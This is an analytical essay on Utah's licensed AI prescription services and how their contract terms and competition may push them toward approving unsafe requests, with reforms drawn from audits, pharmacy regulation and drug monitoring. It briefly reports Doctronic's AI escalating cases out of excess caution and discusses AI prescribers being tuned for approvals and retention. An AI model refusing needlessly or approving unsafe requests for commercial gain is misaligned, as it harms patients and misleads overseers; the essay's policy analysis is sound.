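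Such an experiment could test the leniency condition. With the numbers from the invented garage example, providers that care only about profit should begin to approve unsafe requests when the switching rate passes about 0.42. The researchers could set the switching rate anywhere from 0 to 1 and see whether wrong approvals jump near that point, rise gradually or don't change. To reliably detect a rise in the wrong-approval rate from 5% to 8%, they would need about 1,060 unsafe requests at each setting they compared, and more if agents in the same market behaved alike.

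Applying the results to real services would also require knowing how many refused patients go to a rival. A company can see that a refused patient has left, but not whether she got the drug from another company, asked her own doctor or went without. Researchers could survey refused patients or, with permission, look for later prescriptions in the pharmacy records that providers already consult.

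## The licensed AI prescribers in Utah and what their terms reward

Utah is already running a rough version of this experiment on real patients, though nobody assigns patients to companies at random or decides in advance which requests a provider should refuse. Each AI prescriber works under its own contract with the state, and the terms affect how much it costs the company to be careful.

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to sign *regulatory mitigation agreements*, which set aside particular state rules for one company's product. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must sign too. An agreement lasts up to 12 months. The Office can extend it twice and can end it at any time.

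These companies are "licensed" only in a loose sense, because none of them holds a medical license. In its agreement with Doctronic, the Division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreed procedure.

### The companies and their terms

Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025, and Utah announced the pilot in January 2026. The agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the Office extended it. Nonalgorithmic described the service as running in mid-November, so the Office has probably extended it, though it does not seem to have announced this.

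Legion Health's agreement to renew psychiatric drugs followed in April 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Nolla Health began prescribing for acne on October 5, 2026 and may continue for a year. The state approved two more companies that month, but neither had started by October 8. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises without prescribing drugs. The Office also signed contracts with the state's large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, as KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports.

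The table compares the three prescribers that could already operate. Doctronic's terms come from its agreement, and Legion's come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of its agreement. Nolla's come from accounts of its pilot by the Office, ASCO AI in Oncology and KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
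|---|---|---|---|
| Price to the patient | $4 a renewal | Not in the state's summary | From $4.99 a month |
| Drugs | About 190 common medicines, renewals only | Psychiatric drugs such as Prozac and Zoloft, renewals only | Creams and gels for mild to moderate acne, including first prescriptions |
| What sends a case to a human | Complex cases, conflicting information, possible complications, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Suicidality, mania, severe side effects, pregnancy, or the patient's request | Severe acne, pregnancy, known contraindications, poor results, or the patient's request |
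| Physician review before the prescription goes out | First 250 renewals in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician review afterwards | Next 1,000, then 5–10% a month | Next 1,000, then a monthly sample | Next 500 patients, then a sample |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |
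| Reports to the state | Approvals, refusals, agreement with physicians, complaints and known harms; later also satisfaction and speed | Approvals, refusals, agreement with physicians, complaints and harms | Agreement with physicians, safety stops, escalations, complaints and harms |
| Liability | Company stays liable and must carry malpractice cover or self-insure | Same | Same |

### Terms that push towards leniency

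Doctronic's agreement lists benchmarks for each stage, and one of the first is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves. The agreement sets no target for this share, whereas Cerebral's target was 95%, but it lists the share beside measures where higher is plainly better, such as successful transmission to the pharmacy.

The last stage adds measures of patient satisfaction and the time from a request to its arrival at the pharmacy. Refused patients tend to give lower ratings, so a lenient AI would probably score better on satisfaction. The time measure discourages escalation in particular, because a request that waits for a physician before being approved raises the average, while a refused request never reaches a pharmacy and so doesn't affect it. Both measures take effect just as physicians stop reviewing every case.

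The Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* reports that the state would judge Doctronic's pilot on timeliness, satisfaction, efficiency and cost as well as safety. The state does not pay Doctronic for good results, but they should help the company stay in Utah, add drugs and expand to other states, as it wants to do.

Because review loosens in stages, companies have a strong reason to finish the early ones. By the earlier estimate, a physician's check uses up Doctronic's whole $4 fee. Checking only 5–10% of renewals lowers the average cost to 20 to 40 cents per renewal.

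Escalation has a similar cost. Doctronic's agreement does not reimburse the company for a physician's time, so avoiding an escalation usually saves it money, even though the Office says in its FAQ that its agreements are written so that "a company gains nothing by escalating less."

Nolla saves even more when its patients don't see a physician. According to the Office, they may ask for a free telehealth visit with one at any time. If a visit costs Nolla the $39 that Doctronic charges, it uses up almost eight months of revenue from a $4.99 monthly subscription. Like Cerebral, Nolla also has an incentive to keep subscribers, though an unnecessary acne cream is much less dangerous than an unnecessary stimulant.

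Legion's agreement thresholds look strict, allowing at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases. Their effect depends on whether unnecessary escalations count as disagreements. If Doctronic's early results are typical, its AI escalates about 9% of all cases unnecessarily. If such escalations count, an AI with that record would fail Legion's 98% test through excess caution alone, and could pass only by approving more of those patients. If only wrong approvals count, it could pass by escalating every doubtful case. The state's summary of Legion's agreement does not specify which rule applies.

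The thresholds also put pressure on the reviewers, because a company can advance only if physicians agree with its AI, and it may employ those physicians. For Nolla, the Office requires two "independent" physicians to approve each early prescription. But ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, belongs to the team overseeing the pilot.

Doctronic's agreement weakens another safeguard, the threat of discipline against physicians. The Division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the physician does not deal directly with the patient. An injured patient can still sue, but Doctronic's named physician has less reason to object to leniency than Cerebral's clinicians, whose own licenses were at risk. The Office's FAQ states that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are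 "untouched," which is hard to reconcile with this clause.

### Terms that protect caution

The closed drug lists probably do the most to prevent leniency. No pilot allows controlled substances, so a man looking for stimulants cannot get them from these companies. Doctronic and Legion can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. Most of their customers therefore probably resemble the woman on apixaban, who wants care but cannot see the checks. There are some exceptions, since Doctronic's list includes Viagra and Nolla prescribes tretinoin, an acne drug that people also use against wrinkles.

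This protection will weaken if the lists grow. Matt Pavelle of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add GLP-1 drugs once the system has proved safe. Online sellers readily prescribed those drugs to Chetty and colleagues' secret shopper. Fadul told KSL that he would like Nolla to treat patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control.

The Office has also lengthened Doctronic's most careful stage. Physicians must now check the first 250 renewals in advance for each group of medicines separately, which Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes as each drug class. The drug list has nine classes, so physicians may have to check 2,250 renewals before the AI can work alone in all of them. Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by September, so at most two classes are likely to have reached 250. The Office must also approve moving any group to the next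 stage.

Even the final stage involves more checking than most human prescribers face. If Doctronic renewed a million prescriptions a year, physicians would review 50,000 to 100,000 of them. That is more than enough to detect a rise in the error rate if the reviewers judge honestly, although at least nine in ten of the individual mistakes would be in renewals they never see.

The companies remain liable for harm, but Doctronic seemed to deny this in its terms of service. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." The terms also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient paying $4 a month would have paid $24 in six months, so she could have recovered at most $200, even if a bleed put her in hospital. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice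 clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The Office now states in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

According to the FAQ, companies may self-insure instead of carrying malpractice insurance, which makes the rule looser than some accounts suggest. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), which praises the program, says that companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's clinical decisions. An outside insurer has a reason to watch for leniency because its own money is at risk. A start-up that insures itself lacks that oversight, and it cannot pay a patient more than it owns.

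The largest penalty is losing the agreement, which the Office can end for any reason. Nolla must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians have to approve every prescription again. That should make Nolla careful, but it also gives it a reason not to look too hard for harm. Nolla at least checks on its patients every week. Doctronic must report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware," but its agreement does not require it to contact patients after a renewal to check for harm.

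### The dispute with the medical board

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They said the board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review such programs first.

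The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Office and the Division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They noted that the board's role is advisory and that a physician was still approving every renewal before it went out. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome.

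The review of every renewal was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it is a temporary safeguard, and the board was worried about what would come after it. The state may have no financial interest, but the answer on money left out Doctronic's, which matters more because Doctronic decides how cautious its software is within the limits of the agreement.

The May memorandum took up another criticism, that the AI decides without seeing the patient's health record. The Office considered three options:

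- Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
- Doctronic had to recommend these steps, but a patient could decline both and give a reason.
- Nothing would change.

The Office chose the second, partly to keep the service open to patients without a retrievable record. It also argued that records would add little safety, because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests.

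That argument is weak, because the same memorandum proposed laboratory tests for drugs on the list. Doctronic would need current results on file before renewing apixaban, and a recent blood test before renewing chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. Patients on apixaban would also see a physician after about 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year after that. The FAQ's list of contract changes omits these requirements. It includes the longer first stage and the removal of flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, does mention better health-record requirements and a clearer process for certain drugs, so the Office may have adopted some of the proposals in another form.

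Because patients can decline the appointment, competition could also weaken this safeguard. A patient who came to renew a prescription in minutes will often skip the appointment. Doctronic has little reason to persuade her to attend, because the appointment is free to her and the company has to provide a physician's time.

### What the results measure

At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure, 99.2% before rounding, comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that Doctronic cited in its proposal to the state. The study did not test prescription renewals, and both of Doctronic's founders were among its authors.

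The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of those visits, so the treatment plans must have matched in at least 91 of the 95 visits where the diagnoses differed. Those illnesses may have called for the same treatment, or the study may have defined a match loosely. Either way, a high match rate is poor evidence that the AI isn't lenient unless many of the patients should have been refused what they asked for.

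The results from the pilot itself are more relevant, but the second opinions biased them in the AI's favor. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so second opinions could only raise physicians' agreement with the AI's renewals, in this case from 91% to 97%. Second physicians would probably also have questioned some of the cases that the first approved, had they checked them.

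Still, the disagreements do not look alarming. The health law firm Hooper Lundy reports that reviewers rated the risk to patients as none, minor, or minor to moderate. According to the state's slides, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and the system generally erred towards caution. If physicians disagree with each other that often, it may be hard for Legion's AI to reach 98% agreement, however good it is.

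Fewer than 26% of the 2,317 requests to Doctronic through September ended in a renewal completed by the AI, even though it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its early results. Many requests probably never reached a medical decision, because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or took a drug not on the list. The low completion rate therefore does not prove the AI is strict.

Nolla's figures all come from before the pilot. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations, and Fadul said it had tested over 10,000 cases. The pilot's first stage is too small to reveal rare problems. Even if none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100, though creams and gels are unlikely to be that dangerous.

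### Whether these companies compete on leniency

There is no evidence yet that Utah's AI prescribers compete on leniency. Only Doctronic has published results from its pilot, and they suggest too much caution, if anything. The pilot was still in its first stage at the time, so a physician checked every renewal. There is no clear price war either, since Doctronic now charges for renewals that it once listed as free.

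This is weak evidence that competition is harmless, because there has been little of it. Nolla treats a condition the others do not, and August AI had not opened by early October. The only clear overlap is between Doctronic and Legion, which are both allowed to renew common antidepressants such as Zoloft.

Their rules for those drugs differ. Legion cannot renew prescriptions for anyone who has been in a psychiatric hospital in the past 12 months, according to Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds* (2026). Doctronic's agreement has no such rule, although its AI asks about recent medical events and may escalate the case. A patient Legion turns away could therefore try Doctronic the same day, though no published figures show whether anyone has.

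August AI's arrival will offer a better test. The Office already receives monthly counts of Doctronic's approvals and refusals, and of how often physicians agreed with them. If it published these figures by drug, outsiders could see whether Doctronic became more lenient on drugs that August AI also renews, compared with those that only Doctronic renews. Independent reviewers would have to judge a sample of cases, because a rise in approvals could also come from Doctronic correcting its excess caution.

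### Other states and Congress

Similar markets could open elsewhere. Arizona, Texas and Delaware have programs for waiving rules, according to Hooper Lundy. Wyoming was preparing one in January 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona.

A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises unanswered questions under federal law, including whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission before it reaches patients. The Utah Office says in its FAQ that its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but this does not settle whether the FDA should have reviewed the software.

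Two federal bills would go further. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in January 2025, would allow an AI to prescribe drugs if both the FDA and the state authorized it.

Utah is also considering what should replace its temporary agreements. Its slides for the medical board list several options, including having an AI practice under a physician's supervision or giving it its own license. To earn a license, the AI would complete FDA-evaluated training and a state-monitored "digital residency." A license could be a stronger safeguard than a 12-month agreement if losing it meant losing a permanent business.

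Companies already choose their regulator to some extent. Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company picked Utah partly because the state had the "most mature AI sandbox" and was open to new technology. A state that demands too many safeguards may lose such a company to a neighboring state. Fostering innovation is also one of the three objectives of Utah's Office, and the state mentions about 40 new proposals in its slides.

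But states have shown no sign so far of loosening their terms to attract AI prescribers. Utah tightened Doctronic's terms after the agreement was signed, and it now plans to have outside evaluators examine new proposals. The agreement also covers only Utah residents, so if the state is too lenient, its own residents would be harmed. A law that let an AI approved in one state treat patients in all the others would remove that reason for caution, because a lenient state could then attract companies while most of the harm fell on people in other states.

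## Market designs that stop customers from shopping for approval

A refused customer can often get approval from another provider. Regulators can make this shopping harder or stop providers from earning more when they approve. Either change makes leniency less profitable, even if regulators catch no more wrong approvals.

In the invented city, a wrong pass earned a garage 0.8 × $120 = $96 on average and carried an expected penalty of $50, so the garage passed cars that should have failed. Suppose the state makes every garage look up a car's latest result before testing it, and half of the drivers who would have switched garages no longer do, because the next garage will see the failure. The switching rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and a wrong pass earns only $48, so the garage fails the car. But the margin is only $2, and the garage would still pass the car of a driver worth $130 in future business,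 because that pass would earn 0.4 × $130 = $52.

Online sellers are harder to keep honest because many charge only when they approve, so they lose the sale itself when they refuse. The table assumes a seller that makes $75 on the first sale and otherwise has the same figures as the city garage.

| What the regulator changes | Gain from a wrong approval | Expected penalty | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|---|
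| Nothing | $75 + 0.8 × $120 = $171 | $50 | Approves |
| A shared record halves the switching rate | $75 + 0.4 × $120 = $123 | $50 | Approves |
| The seller charges the same fee for a yes and a no | 0.8 × $120 = $96 | $50 | Approves |
| Shared record and same fee | 0.4 × $120 = $48 | $50 | Refuses |
| The state assigns customers to sellers, who charge the same fee | $0 | $50 | Refuses |

### Assigning the provider and paying from a common pool

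The best evidence on assignment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

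Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. They picked about half of 473 plants at random and changed three things there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
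- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements in unannounced visits.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that to about 5%.

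Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and were more honest where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones. If a regulator only expels dishonest auditors, their successors may behave the same way because they face the same clients.

Average pollution at the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cut their emissions. The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on honesty, because a few extreme readings at the comparison plants contribute a lot to it. It shrinks by almost half when Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

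Every plant in the new scheme got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much assignment achieved by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors were not assigned. The pollution that auditors reported also jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own.

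AI providers could work under such a scheme more easily than auditors, because distance does not matter and software can take the next case immediately. A patient would send her request to a state website, which would assign it at random to a licensed company and pay that company a flat fee. If the company refused, the website could send the case and the reasons for the refusal to one other company.

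The main difficulty would be setting the fee. If the state set it below the cost of escalating hard cases to a physician, companies would have the same reason to skip work as Gujarat's auditors did. The scheme would also have to include every company that could approve the request, or refused patients would go to one outside it. A company would win no extra patients by serving them well, unless the state sent more cases to the companies that did best in independent checks.

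### Charging the same fee for a yes and a no

A milder reform lets customers choose their provider but requires the provider to charge for the assessment instead of the approval. Doctronic, for example, earns nothing when it turns a patient away. If it charged $4 either way, it would no longer lose the fee by refusing.

Charging for each assessment would also discourage shopping. A customer can apply to ten websites in an evening, and if they charge only on approval, he pays nothing for rejections. If they charged $20 per application, he would pay $200.

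But a provider that charges a flat fee still wants future business. New York's garages charged the same fee whether a car passed or failed, and they still passed more cars when they had rivals nearby. Patients refused a drug would also have to pay, which could deter people with little money who are unsure whether they qualify.

The rule has to cover whoever makes the decision as well as the company. The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, tells them not to give prescribers incentives to issue prescriptions (*Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance*, 2025). The equivalent for an AI provider would be a ban on training or selecting its software to increase sales or customer retention. An inspector could check this in the provider's records of how it chose each version.

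### Separating the prescriber from the seller

Doctors in several Asian countries have long sold the drugs they prescribe. In Taiwan in the late 1990s, doctors prescribed drugs at about 97% of outpatient visits. In March 1997 the government told clinics in Taipei and Kaohsiung to stop dispensing most drugs, and a year later it extended the rule to Taichung and Chiayi. It raised doctors' consultation fees to make up for some of the lost profit. Doctors protested and won a large exception that let clinics keep selling drugs if they hired a pharmacist.

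The exception makes it possible to see how drug profits affected prescribing. At clinics without a pharmacist, the share of visits that ended with no prescription rose from 4.7% to 20.9% in the first two cities and from 3.9% to 32.6% in the other two. At clinics that hired one, the share rose only from about 2% to 3%, similar to the change in cities without the rule. Drug spending per visit at clinics without a pharmacist fell by 12% in the first two cities and 36% in the other two, relative to cities without the rule.

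This bears on the disagreement between the two studies of antibiotics in Taiwan over whether doctors prescribed to keep patients or to earn money from drugs. The reform took away the drug profit but left patients as free as before to change doctors, and prescribing fell sharply. The profit was evidently a strong motive, at least in the smaller clinics without a pharmacist. But patients now had to make a second trip for their drugs, so some of the fall may have come from patients asking for fewer. The records also did not list which drugs doctors prescribed, so some of the missing prescriptions may have been useful.

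The exception also limited what the reform could achieve. More than 60% of clinics hired a pharmacist, including over 90% of the busiest. Some of the rest may have found a way around the rule, since 811 clinics in later records sent at least 99% of their outside prescriptions to a single pharmacy. *Why Do Hospitals and Clinics in Taiwan Not Release Prescriptions?* reports that the authorities relied on doctors to release prescriptions voluntarily, and that doctors were less willing to do so when they stood to earn more from the drugs.

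In 2000, South Korea made it compulsory to separate prescribing drugs from dispensing them. Doctors went on strike four times that year, for more than a week each time. Afterwards they provided more services that insurance did not cover and prescribed more expensive drugs. Providers who lose one source of profit may therefore look for another.

Some US states have passed laws to weaken the link between opioid prescribing and profit at pain clinics. *Regulating quasi-legal markets* finds that over-prescribing, doctor shopping and deaths all fell after these laws. The fall in deaths was large compared with the fall in prescriptions, which suggests that the laws mainly affected the most dangerous prescribing.

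Doctronic sends renewals to the patient's own pharmacy, which partly separates prescribing from selling the drug. Online sellers of weight-loss drugs usually sell the assessment and the drug together. A regulator could require them to issue a prescription that the customer can fill anywhere. Customers would lose some convenience, and sellers would probably charge more for the assessment. The regulator would also need to ban payments from pharmacies to prescribers, since a prescriber who earns a commission on the drug has much the same incentive to approve customers as one who sells it.

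### Shared records of prescriptions and refusals

Chetty and colleagues' secret shopper could collect 45 prescriptions partly because most websites had no information about the other prescriptions. American states run prescription drug monitoring programs that could prevent this for opioids and other controlled drugs. Pharmacies report what they dispense, and a doctor can look up a patient's history before prescribing.

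When states left these checks optional, few doctors made them. A year after Florida set up its database, fewer than one in ten of the state's physicians had created a login. Some found the system a nuisance, but doctors who compete for patients have another reason not to search. A search may turn up something that obliges them to refuse, while a rival who doesn't search can approve in good faith. After New York made the checks compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

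*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) compared states before and after they introduced such databases. Optional databases had no detectable effect on signs of misuse. Compulsory checks reduced the share of people who got opioids from five or more prescribers by 8%, the share who used five or more pharmacies by over 15%, and the share who saw four or more new doctors within six months by 15%. The use of antidepressants and cholesterol drugs, which people rarely shop for, did not change. This makes it more likely that the laws caused the other changes.

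Some of the shopping moved across state lines, as people in states with compulsory database checks became more likely to get opioids from prescribers in other states, whose databases were mostly not connected to their own. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* reports that 40 states now require a search in at least some circumstances, which should leave fewer states where people can avoid a check.

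These effects are useful, but they are much smaller than in the invented city, where the record halved the switching rate. If s there fell by only 15%, from 0.8 to 0.68, a wrong pass would still earn the garage about $82, so it would still approve. The comparison is rough because the number of people with five prescribers is not the same as s, but it suggests that a shared record works best alongside another reform.

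An AI provider might respond less than a doctor does. In *Hassle Costs versus Information*, Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022) studied how Kentucky's compulsory database checks affected opioid prescribing in emergency departments. They looked separately at patients who had filled no opioid prescription in the previous six months. The database should have given doctors no reason to refuse these patients opioids, so any fall in prescriptions to them was probably due to the hassle of logging in and searching. Prescriptions to them did fall, and Alpert and colleagues estimate that hassle explains 69% of the total drop in prescribing and information about patients explains the other 31%.

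The hassle of searching the database prevented inappropriate prescriptions fairly selectively. Among patients without recent opioids, doctors prescribed as often as before for injuries such as fractures, but less often for conditions such as low back pain, for which opioids are usually inappropriate. Software can search a database in a moment, so the hassle would not deter an AI provider, and as much as two-thirds of the effect could disappear. But a regulator can easily confirm that the software searches every time. The information may also matter more for online sellers than in an emergency department, where patients cannot choose their doctor.

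A database that records only prescriptions misses much of the shopping for approval. If nine providers refuse a patient and the tenth approves, the database shows one ordinary prescription. Providers would have to record their refusals too for the shopping to be visible. In the earlier example, an unsuitable patient who saw five clinicians had a 41% chance of getting the drug when each had a 10% chance of approving. If a shared record limited him to one second opinion, his chance would fall to 19%.

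A mistaken refusal would then follow the patient to every other provider. Doctronic's AI has often escalated cases out of excess caution, so it may refuse some for the same reason. Each entry should give the reason for the refusal and expire after a short time, and patients should be able to contest it. The next provider should have to reassess the case instead of copying the refusal.

Even a correct refusal can do harm if the patient turns to something worse. NBER's *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022) describes a study of privately insured patients and national health data. After states introduced databases to monitor prescriptions, 13% fewer patients received an opioid prescription, but the share of people who reported using heroin rose by 8%. Deaths from common prescription opioids fell by 7%, but deaths from heroin and fentanyl rose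 enough to offset that decline.

*Prescription opioid supply‐restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications* reports that opioid-related emergency visits in Victoria, Australia, fell after the state introduced compulsory checks and tighter prescribing rules, but that visits related to other substances initially rose. Neither change was statistically significant among people with at least four recent opioid prescriptions.

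Opioids are an extreme case because they are so addictive. Someone who can't renew a prescription for blood pressure pills has no reason to turn to heroin. But if every licensed seller refuses someone a weight-loss drug, that person may well order it from the illegal websites that Ashraf and colleagues tested.

Shared records also reduce patients' privacy, because police, as well as doctors and pharmacists, can search the American databases. The Supreme Court upheld a state's right to keep such records in *Whalen v. Roe* in 1977, and Reason Foundation's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* credits the ruling with encouraging more states to set up monitoring programs. *Opioid deprescribing* warns that monitoring can strain patients' trust and leave pain undertreated.

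A record of refusals could reveal even more. Legion's AI has to pass on patients who are pregnant or suicidal, for example, so the reason for its decision is sensitive. A more private database would be closed to the police and would show a provider only that another had recently refused the same drug. The provider would then have to ask the patient why, and the patient might lie.

### One minimum check for every seller

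A seller of weight-loss drugs that demands a video call will lose customers to rivals that accept a questionnaire. If every seller must check customers' weight, customers gain less by switching, and no seller can cut its price by skipping the check. Compulsory database searches worked better than optional ones for the same reason.

The GPhC imposed such a rule on online pharmacies in February 2025. Prescribers may no longer rely on a questionnaire alone for weight-loss drugs. Chemist+Druggist's *New online pharmacy regs ‘effective immediately’ amid weight loss risks* reports that they must independently verify the customer's height and weight. They can do this by video, in person or from medical records (Kirby and White, 2025, *Patients to face more stringent checks for weight loss jabs*). The GPhC also expects pharmacies to use software that flags suspicious orders, such as several accounts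 with the same payment details, and to audit their decisions to refuse as well as to supply.

Compliance has been patchy. GPhC's *Weight management medicines and services* (2026) reviewed 77 inspection reports from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned these services. Of the 77 pharmacies, 49 fell short on the standard for identifying and managing risks, and 30 fell short on the standard for delivering services safely and effectively. Common failings included having no process to verify a customer's weight. Across all 26 standards, pharmacies fell short on 106 of 2,002 ratings, or 5.3%, but many of those standards, such as clean premises, have little to do with prescribing.

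These figures do not show whether the new rule helped, because they combine inspections from before and after it. They may also exaggerate the problem, since inspectors may have been more likely to mention weight-loss services when they found something wrong.

Complaints about weight-loss services rose from 208 in 2024 to 1,099 in 2025, but this does not show that the rule failed. People learned what to complain about from publicity about the rule, and many of the complaints concerned late deliveries, refunds and a price increase. The GPhC also analyzed the complaints as people first reported them, without checking what later investigations found.

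Some of the complaints nevertheless describe pharmacies competing on leniency. According to the GPhC, pharmacies had used online weight-loss forums to point out ways around eligibility checks or to promote pharmacies that lacked proper checks. One questionnaire listed the medicines that would disqualify a customer, which made it easy to give answers that would pass.

A common rule can make leniency more profitable for the few sellers that break it, because customers whom everyone else refuses will look for them. Inspectors should therefore start with the sellers that customers recommend to each other in forums. Pharmacy inspectors may also need help from other regulators, because pharmacies often work with separate prescribing services. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Staying safe with online pharmacies* reports that the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, has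 raised similar concerns about independent online providers.

The rule has caused problems for patients. Some pharmacies rejected weights that wheelchair users had recorded with a hoist scale. Others demanded photographs of customers in their underwear and wrongly said the regulator required them. The rule has also made extra work for family doctors. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPs raise confidentiality and safety concerns about online prescribing of weight-loss drugs* (2025) reports that many doctors were unsure whether they could trust a pharmacy's assurance that a patient had agreed to share her records.

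Utah could close gaps in the rules for its AI prescribers by requiring every company to make the same minimum checks for a given drug. The state negotiates a separate agreement with each company, which is how Legion and Doctronic came to have different rules for patients who were recently in a psychiatric hospital.

The drawback is that a mistake in the common rule would affect every provider. If the rule wrongly excluded some group of patients, no other provider could accept them. A company that invented a better check might also have to keep running the old one, unless the state let it switch once it had shown that its own check worked at least as well.

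### Pressure through the firms that sellers need

Sellers who ignore regulators still depend on other firms, as the telehealth company Done found when large pharmacy chains stopped filling its prescriptions. Sellers also need a bank to process their card payments and some way to advertise.

Illegal online drug sales may be easiest to disrupt through the banks that handle the payments. *Click Trajectories* (2011), a study by computer scientists led by Kirill Levchenko, traced payments from the team's own purchases of products advertised in spam emails. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, software and counterfeit goods in the study. A seller can replace a blocked website cheaply within hours, but may struggle to find another bank. Later research by some of the same scientists found that complaints to card networks could seriously disrupt these sellers,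 although some found new banks or disguised their payments.

Search engines have faced similar pressure. In August 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million for allowing Canadian pharmacies to advertise prescription drugs to Americans. According to the Justice Department, Google knew that many of these pharmacies sold drugs after an online consultation, without a prescription from the customer's own doctor. It also had notice that many charged extra for such sales because customers without a valid prescription were willing to pay more.

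Google began to require certification from pharmacy advertisers after it learned of the investigation. But the requirement does not cover ordinary search results, many of which still led Ashraf and colleagues to illegal sites in 2023. Some of the advertising has also moved to social media. The GPhC received reports that pharmacies were paying influencers on platforms such as TikTok to promote weight-loss drugs with discount codes.

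Pressure of this kind mainly helps licensed sellers stay cautious. When there are fewer illegal websites, refused customers are less likely to leave, and a licensed seller can't as easily excuse a sale by assuming the customer would get the drug anyway. An AI prescriber depends on even more firms, since it may rent its language model from a developer and needs a network that carries prescriptions to pharmacies. Any of these firms could ask for proof of a license before serving it.

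These firms may also cut off legal sellers. A bank earns little from a small online pharmacy and risks a large penalty if the pharmacy turns out to be illegal, so its safest choice is to close any doubtful account. The pharmacy may get no chance to contest the decision. A regulator could help protect legal sellers by publishing a list of licensed sellers and giving any seller it leaves out a quick way to appeal.

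### What customers would give up

Some of these reforms would raise prices. The fee for an audit in Gujarat nearly doubled, and the repeat measurements cost extra. But the cheap audits had been poor value, since auditors reported only about 35 violations for every 100 that the repeat measurements found. That figure rose to about 86 under the new arrangement. An AI prescriber that must arrange video calls will also charge more than one that needs only a questionnaire, and the calls will improve safety only if they change some decisions.

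Access would also be slower, which matters most for long-term medicines. A patient who runs out of apixaban while she waits for a second opinion may have a stroke. A provider could be allowed to issue a few days' supply of such drugs during the wait, much as pharmacists already do in an emergency, as long as the drug still seems safe for the patient.

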